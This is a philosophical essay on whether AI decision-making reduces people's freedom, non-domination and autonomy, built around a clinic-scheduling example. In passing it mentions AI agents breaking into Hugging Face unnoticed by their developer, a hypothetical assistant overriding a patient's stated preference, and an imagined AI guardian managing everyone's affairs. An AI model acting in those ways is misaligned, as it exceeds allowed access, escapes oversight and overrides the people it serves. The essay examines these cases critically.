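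The American government's refusal to slow AI is also a decision about pace, because it leaves the pace to competition. It may be a mistake, but the people who made it have to face voters, and Anthropic's managers do not. Americans who want a slower pace and those who want faster cures can both campaign for what they want. This makes government the better place for the decision, even for someone who prefers Anthropic's policy. It does not settle the matter for people in other countries, because the leading companies sell their models all over the world, and a patient in Norway or Kenya has no vote in Washington or Beijing.

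## What loss of decision authority does to freedom

A patient in Norway whose clinic uses an American company's model has no vote on how that model changes. Whether this makes her less free depends on whether freedom means that nobody interferes with her, that she is her own master, or that nobody has unchecked power over her.

### Berlin on interference and self-mastery

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1958) distinguished two senses of freedom that people often confuse. Negative freedom concerns how much a person can do without others interfering, and positive freedom concerns who or what controls her.

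Berlin defined interference narrowly. He held that a man who can't jump ten feet into the air, or can't read because he is blind, lacks an ability, not a freedom. By this standard, a patient who forgets how to arrange her own tests is no less free, whatever else she loses. Poverty is a harder case. Berlin thought people call a man who can't afford bread unfree only if they believe other people's arrangements keep him poor. A patient who can't book a test because her clinic closed its telephone line has a similar complaint, even if nobody meant to shut her out.

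Berlin held that a person's negative freedom depends on how many options she has, how easy each is to take up, how much it matters to her plans, how far other people have deliberately opened or closed it, and how she and her society value it. If a clinic replaces a list of thirty appointment slots with one assigned time, it closes twenty-nine options, but a retired patient who would have accepted any of them loses little. Someone who works all day may lose more when a clinic removes only its evening slots.

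An AI system that leaves every option open takes no negative freedom away. Koralus discusses employers who enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Defenders of such defaults see no loss of liberty because no option has been removed. The default does impose a real but small burden since, as Koralus points out, an employee who has not looked at the form must spend time on it to get her full choice back.

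Negative freedom is also compatible with having no say in government. Berlin imagined a liberal-minded despot who leaves his subjects more room to act than many democracies would. A company that ran every medical appointment diary in a country could likewise respect negative freedom if it let patients choose any slot they liked.

Positive freedom comes from the wish to be one's own master, or in Berlin's words "deciding, not being decided for". It depends on whether a person directs the decision process. In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, Brian Patrick Green (2025) argues that people who delegate everything to AI would choose only their ends and never the means, and would depend on AI as a master depends on a slave who does all the work. This standard seems too strict, because a train passenger who chooses her destination and leaves the signals to others still directs her journey well enough,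 unless the train takes her somewhere else and she can't get off.

Green would stop people from choosing such dependence, as he would stop someone from selling herself into slavery. Berlin's best-known warning applies here. Once people distinguish a person's "real" self from her everyday one, they can force her to do something and claim that she has freely chosen it. Berlin accepted that coercing someone for her own good may sometimes benefit her, but he insisted that it is still coercion. An assistant that has studied three years of a patient's bookings might predict that she will be happier with a morning appointment, and override her request for an afternoon one. The prediction could be correct, but she would still not have chosen the morning. (Whether her wishes are themselves her own is a question about autonomy, which has its own theories.)

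### Pettit on domination

The third conception of freedom comes from ancient Rome. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) explains that the Romans contrasted a free person, who could make choices within a standard range of matters regardless of what others wanted, with a slave, who depended on a master's will. The slave was unfree no matter how much latitude the master allowed. Modern philosophers in this tradition, who call themselves republicans, conclude that power can make people unfree even when nobody uses it.

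Matthew Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes the definition that Pettit gave in 1996. One party dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so whenever it likes, without having to answer for it.
3. The interference would affect some of the choices open to the other.

Interfering includes making an option worse as well as removing it. If a clinic still takes bookings by telephone but makes callers wait forty minutes, it has replaced one of their options with a worse one.

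The second condition explains why some interference is not domination. Pettit's example is an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. Similarly, a patient's assistant may refuse to book anything before ten because she told it to. This limits her choice, but she gave the instruction and can cancel it.

The table applies the three conceptions to the patient's appointment. It adds a case where the clinic's system proposes a time but lets her swap it for any other free slot.

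| Arrangement | Non-interference | Self-mastery | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks from the clinic's list | Free | Free | Unfree if the managers can withdraw the list at will |
| Her own assistant books for her | Free | Free while it serves her aims and she can redirect it | Free if she can replace it without much loss |
| The clinic's system proposes a time she can exchange | Free | Free if she directs the choice | Unfree if the managers can end exchanges at will |
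| The clinic's system assigns a time | Less free | Unfree in this matter | Unfree unless she can effectively challenge the system |

The loss in the first row is hard to blame on AI. Patients chose their own times only because the managers allowed it, which became clear to them when the managers gave the choice to a machine. If nothing restrained the managers, then by Pettit's standard they dominated the patients before they bought any software, and the patients lost a privilege rather than a secure freedom.

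Automation can increase domination by making an existing power easier to use. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) measures power by its degree (how much it can do to someone), scope (how much of that person's life it covers) and concentration (how many people are under it). A clinic manager who could rearrange a few patients' weeks with a paper diary could use software to rearrange every patient's week, every day. A supplier serving hundreds of clinics could do so across a country. The supplier's power over each patient may be slight, but few people have ever had such power over so many patients.

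### Whether unused power matters

Critics doubt that republicans have found a separate kind of unfreedom. Jonah Goldwater argues in *Freedom and Actual Interference* that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. Hamilton describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browsing window because targeted adverts on another device might spoil the surprise. Hamilton considers the man dominated although nobody has interfered with him. Following Goldwater's reasoning, one could reply that the tracking has already interfered by taking away his option to shop normally without risking the surprise.

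Another option, which Lazar attributes to the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, is to count the risk of interference as reducing freedom. Suppose two clinics let patients swap appointments. Managers at the first are very unlikely ever to stop this, while managers at the second probably will within a year. On the risk view, patients at the first clinic are much freer. A republican would say that patients at both clinics depend on their managers' goodwill if the managers can stop the swaps with impunity.

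The risk view is more useful to a patient choosing between the clinics. The republican view better explains why she might resent the first clinic anyway, because she would have to stay on good terms with managers who owe her nothing. It also explains why a company's promise to behave well is only a partial remedy. Muldoon and Raekstad point out in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (2022) that such a promise concerns how the company intends to use its power and leaves that power in place.

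This objection also applies to some remedies that republicans welcome. Hamilton counts the "Not Interested" button on social media, and Apple's option of asking apps not to track their users, as "antipower", meaning power that people can use against those who have power over them. These controls help, but if a company can remove the button in its next update, users depend on the company's goodwill to keep it, just as the slave with a generous master depends on the master's.

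### Who holds the power

If domination is dependence on somebody's will, a booking program may be unable to dominate anyone. Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argued in 2022 that government by algorithm could even reduce domination, because algorithms have no will, leave officials less discretion, and are not swayed by hunger or pride. But a bank's lending algorithm might transmit the will of its creators, so Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens need equal influence over the people who run it and a way to challenge its decisions. Their conclusion depends largely on this condition, since a rejected borrower without such influence or recourse would benefit little from the algorithm's lack of a will.

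Muldoon and Raekstad attribute the will behind algorithmic domination to the institution that uses the algorithm. They study food delivery and ride-hailing companies, and call domination "algorithmic" when an algorithm directly determines how the power operates, with no human needed to interpret its instructions. In research they cite, Uber's app showed drivers a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so drivers had to accept trips without knowing where they were going. Companies also deleted workers' accounts automatically, without warning or appeal. Because these practices gave control over workers to the companies, not the software, Muldoon and Raekstad treat owners and managers as the dominating agent. They would do so even if the system needed no human intervention, because owners and managers chose to install it and continue to run it.

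*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) goes further, arguing that people outside an AI system set its purposes, that the system has no agency in any meaningful sense, and that calling it an agent diverts attention from the companies and authorities responsible. The last point is a fair warning, because the clinic's managers might prefer patients to blame "the system" for a decision the managers made. But even a system whose purposes are set by others can do things that nobody intended or can promptly stop.

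For that reason Lazar thinks a system itself may hold power. He gives three conditions: it can substantially affect someone, it could have acted otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls it. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases, but doesn't claim they are conscious or morally responsible. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives this some support by arguing that AI systems could count as agents that make choices, although it notes that most earlier work on the question reached more negative conclusions.

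Lazar's third condition is the one that commercial chatbots may not meet. Their developers retrain them, restrict what they may discuss and can withdraw them. Lazar observes that when a model refuses a request under its developer's rules, the company is using the model to govern its users. It is more accurate to say that the company holds the power and the model has some discretion in exercising it, much as an official does. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing come closer to meeting the condition.

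Power over the clinic's patients is probably divided between the managers, who decide whether to use the software, and the supplier, who decides how it ranks patients. If the managers have dismissed their receptionists and can't inspect the ranking, the supplier may have unchecked power over the managers too. Lazar describes something similar in American courts, where judges in many places used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The head of the company that made it could affect thousands of bail decisions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously, nobody could have influenced so many decisions without going through legislatures or the courts.

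### Power that belongs to nobody

The power may also belong to nobody. Muldoon and Raekstad mention a fictitious legislator who sets up an oppressive regime run by automata and dies soon afterwards. They call this algorithmic domination, but leave open whether only agents can dominate. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a more realistic case, in which an AI agent trades shares from accounts it controls and continues after its owner dies. The paper suggests finding ways to hold either the AI or somebody connected with it accountable.

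Starting a machine does not guarantee that a person can still control it. Some argue that a human is always in control because somebody started the machine. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this argument to a commander whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, since he could choose whether to activate it. That is a good reason to blame him, but it does not show that he could have called the weapon back. Blaming him does not protect anyone still in the weapon's path, who needs a person able to stop it now, just as blaming a dead legislator does not help the people still subject to his laws.

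Some writers instead widen the definition of domination. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies* includes subjection to impersonal decisions as well as to another agent's will. This fits the way people try to anticipate such decisions, much as a slave anticipates a master's moods. Drivers try to guess what an app will reward, and Hamilton describes a teenager who changes how she treats her friends to improve her position in Snapchat's friend rankings. But farmers anticipate the weather too, and it would be odd to say that the weather dominates them. Berlin quotes Rousseau's remark that only ill will, not the nature of things, maddens people.

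The narrower definition therefore seems better, provided that nobody treats it as an excuse. Unlike the weather, AI systems are built by people, who can usually change them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI systems from markets, on the grounds that an AI system has identifiable boundaries and produces particular outputs, so people can regulate or contest it without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. In practice, the patient should ask who could change the system. If somebody could and doesn't have to answer to her, that person or company dominates her. If nobody could, she may not be dominated, but her position could be even worse, because she has nobody to persuade, vote out or sue.

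### What speed adds

People need time to use a check on power. Many delivery and ride-hailing companies adjust the pay for each job in real time, and workers can't control whether or how this happens. Muldoon and Raekstad report that workers compare notes in WhatsApp and Facebook groups to guess how the algorithms operate. Even a correct guess may soon be out of date. A courier who successfully disputed one fare would gain little if the company calculated the next one differently.

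Governments have the same difficulty with technology companies. Hamilton argues that the companies' speed and secrecy protect them from oversight and leave them to regulate themselves. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, OpenAI blocked his access. The company made a decision about a public election without having to answer to voters, though most of them might have agreed with it.

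Frequent changes also weaken the objection that domination is only a possibility. Suppose that each time a supplier updates the clinic's software, there is a 5 per cent chance that it removes the patient's right to exchange her slot, and that these chances are independent. The chance that she loses it within *n* updates is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Over two years, this probability is 5 per cent with a single update and about 71 per cent with monthly updates. These invented figures show how a power that somebody might use can become one that somebody probably will use. A republican and a defender of the risk view would then both have reason to object. The people who hold the power can also change. Lazar cites Twitter, where the change of leadership in 2022 showed how easily the intentions behind a platform can change with its owner.

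One remedy is to challenge the power to change the terms, rather than each change. A ruling that the supplier must not alter rankings without consulting patients would cover every later version. The clinic could also delay each change until patients had time to object. It could let urgent repairs take effect at once, but have them lapse after a month unless a patients' panel approved them. Most existing legal rights to contest automated decisions offer neither protection, because they apply only to individual decisions already made.

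People also have to be able to find out that the terms have changed. A thirty-day delay would be useless if the supplier described every change as "performance improvements". MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises a paper in which Lazar argues that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, and warns that opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

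### Systems that no individual controls

The strongest objection to this is that every complex society rests on systems that no individual controls. No one person sets the price of bread or decides how the electricity grid works. If depending on such systems made people unfree, they would have been unfree long before AI. Hamilton considers a version of this objection, that newspapers and television have long been able to shape opinion in the same way, and replies that republicans can criticise those media too. His reply is consistent, but it suggests that AI is not the main source of the problem.

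Researchers disagree about how new the problem is. Ugur Aytac (2022) sees a new type of domination in social media companies' power to regulate public communication, while Muldoon and Raekstad see an extension of the power bosses already had. Muldoon and Raekstad's description is more convincing for gig workers, since employers hid information and dismissed people long before they had apps.

A better reply to the objection is that a person can be free without controlling every system she depends on, if people control the system together and each can challenge what it does to her. Pettit holds that democratic laws can promote freedom when they follow the interests that citizens avow. Goldwater agrees that laws can liberate people, but because a law that interferes with them somewhat also protects them from greater interference. On either account, a patient can be free under rules she did not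 write.

This reply also distinguishes the grid from an unregulated AI system. An electricity company may have to publish its prices, answer to a regulator and deal with complaints. In a competitive bread market, no single baker can set the price at will. A supplier that can change its AI model overnight and answers to nobody faces neither restraint. Lazar asks that power serve the right ends, follow the right procedures and belong to the right people, so that "we collectively have power over those who individually have power over us". In the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google chose a method of smartphone contact tracing that protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. Lazar argues that public health authorities should have made that decision, even if the companies struck the right balance.

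Customers' ability to leave is sometimes a check in itself, as when a patient changes clinics or someone deletes a social media account. But Hamilton argues that avoiding data-gathering algorithms altogether can mean giving up much of the internet, including for work, and that people who leave a platform still live under politicians whom its users helped to elect. Changing clinics would also achieve little if every clinic nearby used the same software.

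Several proposals would give people collective control. Muldoon and Raekstad favour co-operatives such as CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery workers with its own software. Its members can decide together what counts as an acceptable delivery time and what the app should aim for. A courier still receives instructions from an algorithm, but shares control over it. Christiaens (2024) also sees new opportunities for worker autonomy in such platforms, but warns that they must overcome serious challenges to become a realistic alternative.

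Aytac's later article, *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* (2024), proposes boards of randomly selected citizens with authority over the algorithms of large platforms. This would limit the companies without giving governments much more power over public debate. Random selection would also make the boards harder for a company or party to pack, though the members might depend heavily on experts to explain the algorithms. Hamilton wants institutions above the nation state, since companies operate across borders. Such institutions would answer the Norwegian patient's complaint most directly, but she would have very little influence over them.

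Collective control does not guarantee much personal freedom. In a 1962 interview reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin observed that people who care only about the source of authority may not mind how much of their lives it controls, as long as they or their representatives exercise it. He saw no way to reconcile this with the view that each person should have the fullest opportunity to live her own life. Suppose the clinic's patients voted nine to one to let an AI system schedule all appointments in the morning. A woman who works nights and sleeps until two would have had her vote, but she would still need a right to request an afternoon appointment.

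## What loss of decision authority does to autonomy

Suppose a clinic gives a woman who works nights a right to afternoon appointments. On most accounts, she is free to arrange her treatment around her work. But she may still lack autonomy if she has her desires only because a machine steered her towards them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), autonomy concerns whether the desires and values that move her are independent and authentically hers.

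Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire a person's own, and autonomy depends on different parts of second-order authority in their different theories. The same AI system can therefore leave someone's autonomy intact according to one theory and damage it according to another.

### Frankfurt on desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) observes that people want things and also have second-order desires, which are desires to have, or not to have, certain desires. (Second-order decisions are different: they are decisions about how to decide.) For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. If someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

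Frankfurt regards second-order volitions, which are desires about which of one's desires should prevail, as essential to being a person. A creature without them, which he calls a wanton, may reason carefully about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires prevails. Frankfurt compares three addicts who cannot resist a drug. The first hates his addiction and fights it, so the craving moves him against his will. The second is a wanton and doesn't care whether the craving prevails. The third is delighted to be addicted and would renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt concludes that this willing addict's will is not free, because he would act on the craving even if he wanted not to, but that he still takes the drug freely, because he has the will he wants.

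On this theory, a person is autonomous as long as she acts on the motives she wants to act on. She is not autonomous if she wants to act on her wish to sleep but watches videos until two in the morning because an app is good at holding her attention. A patient who wholeheartedly wants an assistant to run her diary loses no autonomy by letting it do so.

Frankfurt's theory gives authority itself little protection. He holds that someone who loses her freedom of action without realising it may have as free a will as before, so a clinic could secretly ignore its patients' choices without making their wills any less free. On his account, it also matters little where a desire came from. In a footnote, Frankfurt imagines that someone deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction, and concludes that both people may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. A company that made its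 assistant habit-forming might likewise be responsible for the habit, but its contented users would still be acting of their own free will.

### Dworkin and Christman on where approval comes from

Someone who manipulates a person's desires may also manipulate her approval of them. Her approval would then need further approval, and so on without end. Frankfurt replies that a decisive commitment stops the series, because a person without reservations has no further question to ask. But a skilful manipulator could presumably produce a decisive commitment too.

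According to Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin dealt with this by requiring a person to identify with her desires and values after critical reflection, and requiring that reflection to be free of influences that make it alien to her. Vice argues that someone can meet both conditions and still not be autonomous. Dworkin later defined autonomy mainly as a capacity, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* offers a similar definition: the capacity to assess one's basic desires and values, revise them if there is reason to, and act on those one endorses.

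A person can keep a capacity without using it all the time. The patient could let an assistant book her appointments for years without thinking about it, as long as she could still question the arrangement and change her mind. This view comes closer than Frankfurt's theory to protecting the power to take a decision back, or at least the mental part of it. She would lose that capacity if she came to rely on the assistant's opinion even when deciding whether to keep the assistant.

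John Christman, also an American philosopher, asks how a desire developed. Roughly, his test is whether the person would accept, or at least not reject, the process that gave her the desire if she considered it with a clear head. Suppose the patient has come to prefer early appointments because the clinic's list always starts with them. The preference is her own if she wouldn't mind learning this, but not if she would feel used.

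Because the test is hypothetical, she can pass it without learning about the list. But nobody can apply the test if nobody can find out how an AI system has shaped her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also doubts that looking at a person's history avoids the earlier problem. That doubt seems reasonable, since the same history produced the person who now judges it. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) argues that theories like Frankfurt's and theories like Dworkin and Christman's both have trouble with how people's attributions of autonomy change.

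### Raz on options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz holds that an autonomous life requires the mental abilities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit, with enough food and water to live on but only trivial choices to make. The man lacks adequate options, even though nobody put him there.

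It is hard to say when a range of options is adequate. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall examines Raz's suggestion that people need options that let them exercise, or decline to develop, the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining and forming affections. Wall objects that an Old Order Amish community could pass this test, though he thinks it gives its members too few options. A general list of options also leaves out what particular people have built their lives around. If market pressure destroys family farms, a farmer who has organised his life around one may have dozens of other occupations open to him and still be unable to live the life he chose. Wall calls an option vital when someone needs it to live the life they have chosen.

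Raz's conditions protect the alternatives that second-order authority needs. An AI system could take over all of a person's trivial choices with little harm to her autonomy. If it left her only trivial choices, such as the colour of her appointment reminders, she would be in the position of Raz's man in the pit. She must also actually have options, not just believe that she does. Wall describes someone who deliberates over several options, picks the best, and later learns that it was the only one available.

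### Relational accounts

Relational theories of autonomy start from people's dependence on others for most of their options and much of the confidence to use them. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli recalls the argument of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and later feminist scholars that the ideal of rational control and independence reflected a male idea of the self and left out care and relationships.

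In weaker relational theories, relationships help people become autonomous, as when parents let a child make her own choices and live with the results. In stronger ones, a certain social standing is part of autonomy itself, so someone who has to obey others is not autonomous, however well she reflects. The philosopher Paul Benson connects autonomy with self-worth, arguing that people must be able to trust their own capacity to decide.

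These theories protect the part of decision-making authority that depends on recognition by other people. A patient could lose that recognition even if her values and appointment options stayed the same. If her doctor, the receptionist and her sister all checked what she told them against the AI assistant's record, and believed the record over her, she might stop thinking of herself as someone whose word counts. This loss overlaps with domination, but could happen even if she had enforceable rights against everyone involved. AI can also raise a person's standing, as it seems to have done for the father in Singapore who learned enough from a chatbot to judge his son's clinicians.

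The stronger version holds that a person under others' command cannot be autonomous, even if she freely chose that life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this has the drawback of building a view about which lives are acceptable into the theory. A nun who took her vows after years of thought, for example, would not count as autonomous.

### Having values and acting on them

The philosopher Carina Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?*, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs and values are her own and not the product of manipulation. Agency means that she can effectively make choices and take charge of important parts of her life. Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman focus mostly on authenticity, while Raz's requirement that a person have options concerns agency.

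A patient could lose agency without losing authenticity, or the reverse. If the clinic assigns her appointments, she may know that she wants her regular doctor but be unable to act on it. If she can choose from thirty slots but picks the earliest because years of using the list have taught her to, she has agency. It is doubtful, though, whether her choice is authentic, and a longer list would not change that.

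Prunkl argues that delegation need not reduce autonomy. In her example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose what he likes. Sarah gives up no autonomy as long as she asks voluntarily and knows what she is agreeing to, and Prunkl thinks the same holds when people delegate to AI. She adds that dependence is not in itself a loss, since everyone already depends on electricity and on other people. She would judge it by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible.

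This seems right about the moment when Sarah asks, but it doesn't cover the following months, when eating what John buys may change what she likes.

### The argument from time

People need time to form values and to examine them. One can build an argument against rapid change on this fact:

1. A value is a person's own only if she has had a real chance to reflect on it, revise it and endorse it.
2. This takes time, partly because people often have to live with something before they know what they think of it.
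3. Her conclusion remains valid only if her options, and the influences on her, have not changed in ways that matter to it.
4. AI can change them faster than she can reach a conclusion.
5. She may therefore never reach a settled view on these matters that she could call her own.

According to Frankfurt, a person whose second-order desires remain in conflict may have no preference about which desire should move her. She then either cannot act at all or acts without really taking part, as a "helpless bystander" to her own motives.

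A simple calculation shows how sharply the pace could matter. Suppose the patient needs three months without a relevant change to settle what part she wants AI to play in her treatment, and each change sends her back to the start. If changes arrive at random, *n* times a year on average, her average wait in years until she has had those three months is

(e^(*n*/4) − 1) ÷ *n*

| Relevant changes per year | Average wait |
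|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 months |
| 4 | 5 months |
| 12 | 19 months |
| 24 | 17 years |

Doubling the pace from 12 to 24 changes a year makes her wait more than ten times as long. These figures are invented, and the assumption that she starts over after each change is too strict, because people keep much of what they have already worked out. Her wait also depends on how many changes matter to her. If only a quarter of the 24 do, it falls to seven months.

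The first premise is too strong if it requires long deliberation. Frankfurt himself observes that some people are kind when they want to be kind, without forethought or struggle. Not everyone thinks autonomy requires a settled view, either. Cavalli, following the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, describes autonomy as an ongoing process that a person never has to finish. This sets a weaker requirement, though a person would still need to catch up with changes in her own life now and then.

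The third premise is weak where people have general convictions. A woman who has long wanted to die at home does not have to reconsider whenever a hospital buys new monitoring software. The argument therefore applies best to questions on which she has no long-held conviction, such as how much of her future illness she wants a machine to predict.

Change can also help people reflect on their values. Many people question their upbringing only after moving away from it, and people with stable lives may leave their values unexamined for decades. Wall agrees that people need to be open to new ways of living, although he warns that too much rapid change undermines self-direction. He suspects that no range of options could be adequate for everyone in a modern society, because preserving old options that some people need can block new ones that others want.

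### Whether speed alone is enough

Rapid change does the least harm when people can see it and undo it. If a supplier explains each new version plainly and keeps the old one running, it hardly matters how often new versions appear, because a patient can stay with the old one until she has made up her mind.

Rapid change undermines autonomy by itself only if keeping up with it leaves a person no time for anything else. Raz gives the extreme example of a woman on a desert island whom a wild animal hunts so relentlessly that she can think only of escape. Someone who had to study notices from forty online services every week would be in a very mild version of her position. That person would probably stop reading the notices and no longer know what had changed.

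Opaque change can do harm at any speed. If the clinic reordered its list only once in ten years without telling anyone, the patient could spend the whole decade reflecting on her preference for early appointments and still misunderstand where it came from.

Irreversible change can do harm even when it is slow, but speed makes the harm worse. If family farms disappear over forty years, a farmer can finish his working life and his children can choose other work, but if it takes only four years, he loses the life he chose and has little time to build another. Raz points out that the longer and more deeply people commit themselves to a project, the harder they find it to replace.

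Slowing AI down is therefore only one way to protect people's ability to reflect. Clear notices and old versions that still work would often protect it just as well, although they would not have saved the farm.

### Autonomy over a whole life

One objection to these worries is that autonomy is a feature of a person's life as a whole, not of each decision in it. Dworkin distinguished freedom, which concerns particular acts, from autonomy, which he regarded as a more global condition. An addicted smoker may be unable to resist cigarettes and still run the rest of his life well. Likewise, a person who lets AI choose her groceries, routes and appointments may still decide what purposes those choices serve.

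This is largely right, and the argument from time even supports it. If delegating errands saves the patient an hour a week, she gains about fifty hours a year to think about larger questions, although she may not use them that way.

But many small delegations can together have an effect that nobody agreed to. Suppose one AI system chooses what a young man reads, another suggests people he might like to meet, and a third filters the jobs he hears about. He agreed to each system, and each covers only part of his life. Together they greatly influence what he will want in ten years, though he never agreed to let anyone decide that.

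People can also autonomously choose a life in which they will have little autonomy. Wall takes up the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between an autonomously chosen life and autonomous living. John Stuart Mill believed that women entered polygamous Mormon marriages freely, yet he regarded those marriages as a kind of slavery. If Mill was right, the women chose their lives but did not go on governing them. A person who permanently handed every important decision to AI at thirty would be in a similar position at fifty.

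Binding commitments, including marriages between equals, are among the main ways people direct their lives, and Wall doesn't conclude that people should keep every option open. The objection therefore succeeds for someone who still has enough options and can reconsider the pattern of her delegations as a whole. The number of delegations isn't enough to show whether she can, because letting a machine decide whether she should leave her husband could matter more than letting it book a thousand appointments.

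### The satisfied user

A satisfied user may feel she has lost nothing. If the patient likes the clinic's system, never thinks about choosing her own appointments and would not want to go back, it may seem presumptuous to tell her that her autonomy has suffered.

The usual answer is that her preferences may have adapted, meaning that she came to hold them because her options shrank. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster named his book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A patient who has not been able to choose her doctor for five years may likewise stop minding whom she sees. Her contentment would then be a result of the loss, so it could not show that she had lost nothing.

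Not every adaptation is suspect. Most people would admire a violinist who realises that she will never play professionally, thinks it over and takes up teaching, knowing what she gave up and why. The patient may have become indifferent without noticing the change, and might fail Christman's test by objecting to it on finding out. One practical check is to give the option back. If the fox can reach the grapes and still leaves them, he probably doesn't want them. The check is imperfect, because a patient who has forgotten how to compare doctors may decline the choice for that reason alone.

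Someone whose preferences have not adapted to her situation may still lack autonomy. Wall imagines a person whose life fits her values very well, but who did not choose it and cannot change its course. He thinks she lacks something, because living on one's own terms includes having some control. In Prunkl's terms, her values may be authentic, but she has little agency. That is a loss of autonomy, although she may have gained enough in other ways to think it worthwhile.

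In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and in effect becomes everyone's guardian, like a conservator who manages the affairs of an incapacitated adult. He compares the contented people under its care to the "happy slaves" whom American defenders of slavery described. Krook holds that nothing could compensate these people for their lost autonomy, and that people without freedom cannot be truly happy.

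His historical example supports a different lesson. The men he quotes on how happy slaves were, George Fitzhugh and James Henry Hammond, were defending slavery. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, explained that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Anyone who believed Fitzhugh and Hammond was letting other people speak for the slaves. A critic comes uncomfortably close to doing the same when he rejects AI users' own reports that they are content because he has already assumed they can't be happy.

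The idea of adapted preferences can let an observer treat a person's agreement as proof that she is content and her disagreement as proof that she is deceived, or the reverse, as suits him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have judged members of oppressed groups non-autonomous for failing to meet some criterion of autonomy. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) see a similar danger in AI governance. In *Situating Vulnerability*, they warn that important decisions may shift from users to chatbots, but they oppose sorting users into vulnerable groups because the label can justify overriding a person's own account of what she needs. They would have a chatbot respond to signs of trouble in a particular conversation and drop its assessment when the situation passes.

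The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy from ideal autonomy. Most adults have basic autonomy, the minimal status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself, which is a barrier to unchecked paternalism. Ideal autonomy, with no manipulative or distorting influences, is a goal that few people, if any, reach. An adapted preference usually shows only that somebody falls short of the ideal, which is a good reason to offer her more information and options, but not to decide for her. The clinic could publish its list of slots again, explain what had changed, and give patients a few months to try choosing for themselves. If the patient did so and still asked the clinic to pick a time, it should.

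## Whether better decisions justify handing them over

One reason to let a machine arrange a patient's appointments is that she wants it to. A more ambitious argument is that she ought to let a machine decide whenever it would decide better, even if she would rather decide herself. People already accept something like this when they follow a doctor's advice they dislike. If an AI system can judge her test results more accurately than anyone at the clinic, insisting on her own judgment could shorten her life.

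### Raz on legitimate authority

Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. The main part of his theory, the normal justification thesis, holds that an authority is legitimate if a person would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by trying to follow them directly. For example, a patient has reasons to get her blood tests done before she sees the specialist and to miss as little work as possible. If a system schedules her appointments to meet these aims better than she would, the thesis supports following its schedule.

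Raz was writing about authorities whose commands create duties, and a booking assistant doesn't give commands. But in a passage quoted in *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017), Raz compares following an authority to taking advice or using "technical devices". He thinks people remain self-reliant in all these cases because they use their own judgment to decide what to rely on.

To benefit from a better decision-maker, a person has to stop second-guessing it. Suppose the patient picks the better of two arrangements 70 per cent of the time and the system does so 85 per cent of the time. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she always ends up with her own choice and is still right only 70 per cent of the time. Raz accordingly holds that a legitimate directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons. This is a problem for anyone who wants a human to check every automated decision,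 because a reviewer who chooses less well than the system can cancel its advantage. The patient does better if she overrules the system only when she knows something it doesn't, such as that her sister can no longer drive her.

The authority must also base its directives mainly on reasons that apply to the people under it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains that an authority may do this indirectly, for instance by considering what a bureaucracy needs to function. A clinic's system could therefore consider the doctors' hours, but it would fail this test if the managers set it up mainly to shorten their telephone queues.

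Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they can't rely on it to improve their decisions. This condition is hard to meet with AI. The patient would need to see the results of about 64 appointments to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that the system's 85 per cent is better than her own 70. At twelve appointments a year, that would take more than five years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Somebody else could test each version on thousands of patients, but the results would be better evidence of whether it avoids clashes than of whether it serves what this patient cares about.

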